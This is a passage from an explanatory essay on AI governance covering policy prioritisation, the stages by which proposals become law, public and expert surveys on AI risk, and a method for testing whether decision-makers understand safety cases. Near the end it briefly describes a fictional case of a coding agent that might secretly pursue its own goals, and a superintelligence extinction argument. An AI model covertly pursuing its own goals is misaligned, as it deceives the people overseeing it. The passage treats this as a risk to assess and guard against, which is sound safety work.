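Judgements about whether a policy would help or harm can easily change. He left out American subsidies for chip-making and AI research, which he had weakly favoured a year earlier. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring advanced AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind again. He also left out new global institutions because he had not seen a proposal that looked both feasible and effective. He thought the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to follow.

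Some of the listed proposals, including incident reporting, testing and protection against theft, have since become law in at least one jurisdiction. An antitrust exemption was still in dispute in late 2026.

More recent writers have looked for policies that do not depend on predicting the future precisely. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means tracing a policy's effects through a detailed story of how events might unfold. Some proposals that look excellent at first fail this test. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, use a related standard. A low-regret policy is one that people are unlikely to wish they had avoided, however AI develops. In the example of the two laws, incident reporting is low-regret because it has no chance of doing harm. But a cautious donor or government could fill its whole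 agenda with such measures and never attempt the riskier ones that a catastrophe might require.

### How a proposal becomes policy

All these comparisons assume that a government will adopt the proposal and carry it out as its author intended. Perry and Uuk argued in 2019 that researchers had focused on which policies would be ideal and paid too little attention to how governments make policy, a process they described in five stages.

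| Stage | What happens | Why AI risk is difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the problem and setting the agenda | People come to see an issue as intolerable and as the government's business | The danger seems remote and abstract |
| Formulation | Officials, experts and interest groups draft options | Many ideas are too costly or lack a clear way of working |
| Adoption | Legislators choose, amend or drop an option | Opponents can block it, and rival coalitions distrust each other |
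| Implementation | Agencies put the law into effect | Goals are hard to state clearly, and agencies need money and skilled staff |
| Evaluation | Somebody checks whether the policy worked | Nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen |

Perry and Uuk borrow a theory in which an issue gets onto the agenda when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. Such a "policy window" may close quickly. For example, President Clinton made health care reform a priority after the 1992 election, but the window closed when his bill failed.

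Open Philanthropy describes a case in which people used a policy window well. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two foundations paid for a study of its nuclear weapons. The physicist Ash Carter presented the study to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar in November, and they built a consensus in the Senate within about a month. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Carter's group had a proposal ready when the problem became urgent, which is a good argument for drafting AI policies before there is political demand for them.

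The type of policy also affects the politics. A basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI would move money between classes, so Perry and Uuk expect a national fight over it. Safety standards would mostly concern regulators, experts and companies. That makes them easier to pass quietly but gives the companies more influence over what they contain.

These considerations can reverse a ranking. In the example of the two laws, suppose licensing is certain not to backfire, so it is worth 40 units, and has a 70 percent chance of surviving each of the five stages. It then has only a 17 percent chance of surviving all five, which lowers its expected value to about 7 units. If incident reporting has a 90 percent chance at each stage, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving all five and an expected value of about 18 units. A policy can also survive in a weaker form, as New York's law did when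 amendments cut its maximum fines by 90 percent.

Perry and Uuk acknowledge that critics dispute the five-stage model, partly because it does not explain what moves a policy from one stage to the next. They also limit their discussion to federal republics and leave out international agreements. They raise many more questions than they answer, but they are right on their main point, that an estimate of a policy's value should include the chance that a government will carry it out.

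Implementation was still a weak point in 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses 24 countries and finds most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organization, but weaker in technical safety, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

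### What the public and the experts wanted

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Eighty-two percent agreed that people should manage AI and robots carefully. Forty-one percent supported developing AI, and 22 percent opposed it. Asked about machines that could do nearly all economically relevant work better than people, 34 percent expected a harmful effect and 26 percent a good one. Twelve percent thought the effect could be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction. The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance of such machines by 2028, much sooner than most researchers expected them.

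The 82 percent figure is weaker evidence of public support for regulation than it looks. It is easy to agree that a technology needs careful management when the question doesn't mention a price or a particular law. Perry and Uuk thought few people would organize around AI risk because it was so abstract.

Researchers had more specific views. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The same survey produced the forecasts of advanced AI by 2060. Sixty-eight percent thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority. Fifty-nine percent wanted machine-learning institutions to review research for possible harm before publication, which is notable in a profession that values openness. Respondents trusted scientific and international organizations much more than national militaries to guide the technology.

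In later surveys, specialists answered questions about policies directly. Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which 107 of 229 invited people answered in October and November 2022. They gave their views on funding each of 53 possible goals and described their "theory of victory", or main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI. Rethink Priorities shares the results only with people who request access, which has limited their use in public debate.

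For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society what the laboratories should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each of 50 suggested practices. Seven practices had 98 percent agreement, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models.

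The disagreements are more informative. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most opposition, at 16 percent, followed by letting laboratories scrutinize one another, at 15 percent, and banning the open-sourcing of unsafe models, at 14 percent. Notifying other laboratories had the lowest average score. Three of these four practices would directly affect competition between developers, where the race models suggest agreement matters most.

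Schuett and colleagues chose their sample for its expertise in AGI safety and governance, so respondents were likely to favour precautions. They also did not have to choose between practices or consider their costs. The survey therefore shows which practices would meet little resistance among specialists, but not which would reduce the risk most. Respondents from the laboratories agreed with the practices more strongly than academics did, perhaps because they understood the risks better, or because their employers already followed the practices or planned to.

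*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a more recent study that used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' responses. The 272 participants ranked weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, concentration of power and false information among the most important risks. They thought practical measures and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks but not eliminate them, and they put the remaining chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for several risks.

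These estimates are well above the researchers' median estimate of 2 percent in the 2019 survey, although the Delphi study asked a different group about many separate risks. A 10 percent risk remaining after regulation would be far too high for an airline or a nuclear plant. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls for liability, compulsory insurance and monitoring so that developers bear more of the cost.

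### Testing whether decision-makers understand

Surveys and calculations are of little use if the decision-maker does not understand them. Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this is becoming less true, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human has properly thought through.

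Their method has two parts. First, a team writes down why its understanding is good enough for the decision, which involves four checks:

- the argument is logically consistent
- evidence supports it
- its simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision
- it fits what outside sources report, or explains why it differs

The decision-maker must then show that they personally understand the system, the safety argument, the decision and how the team has framed it. Tests check whether they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it when the evidence changes. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters.

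The check on simplifications would have revealed the problem with the licensing law. Treating the chance that the law backfires as zero is harmless if the true chance is 2 percent, but leads to the wrong choice if it is 20 percent. To understand the decision well enough to make it, a minister needs to know the probability at which the ranking of the options changes.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. The danger was that the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. They also applied the method to the much more uncertain argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In both cases they could set out what the decision-maker needed to understand, and in the robotics case, doing so led them to change the system and its safety argument. They designed tests for the decision-maker, but nobody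 has taken them yet, so there is no evidence on whether passing them leads to better decisions.
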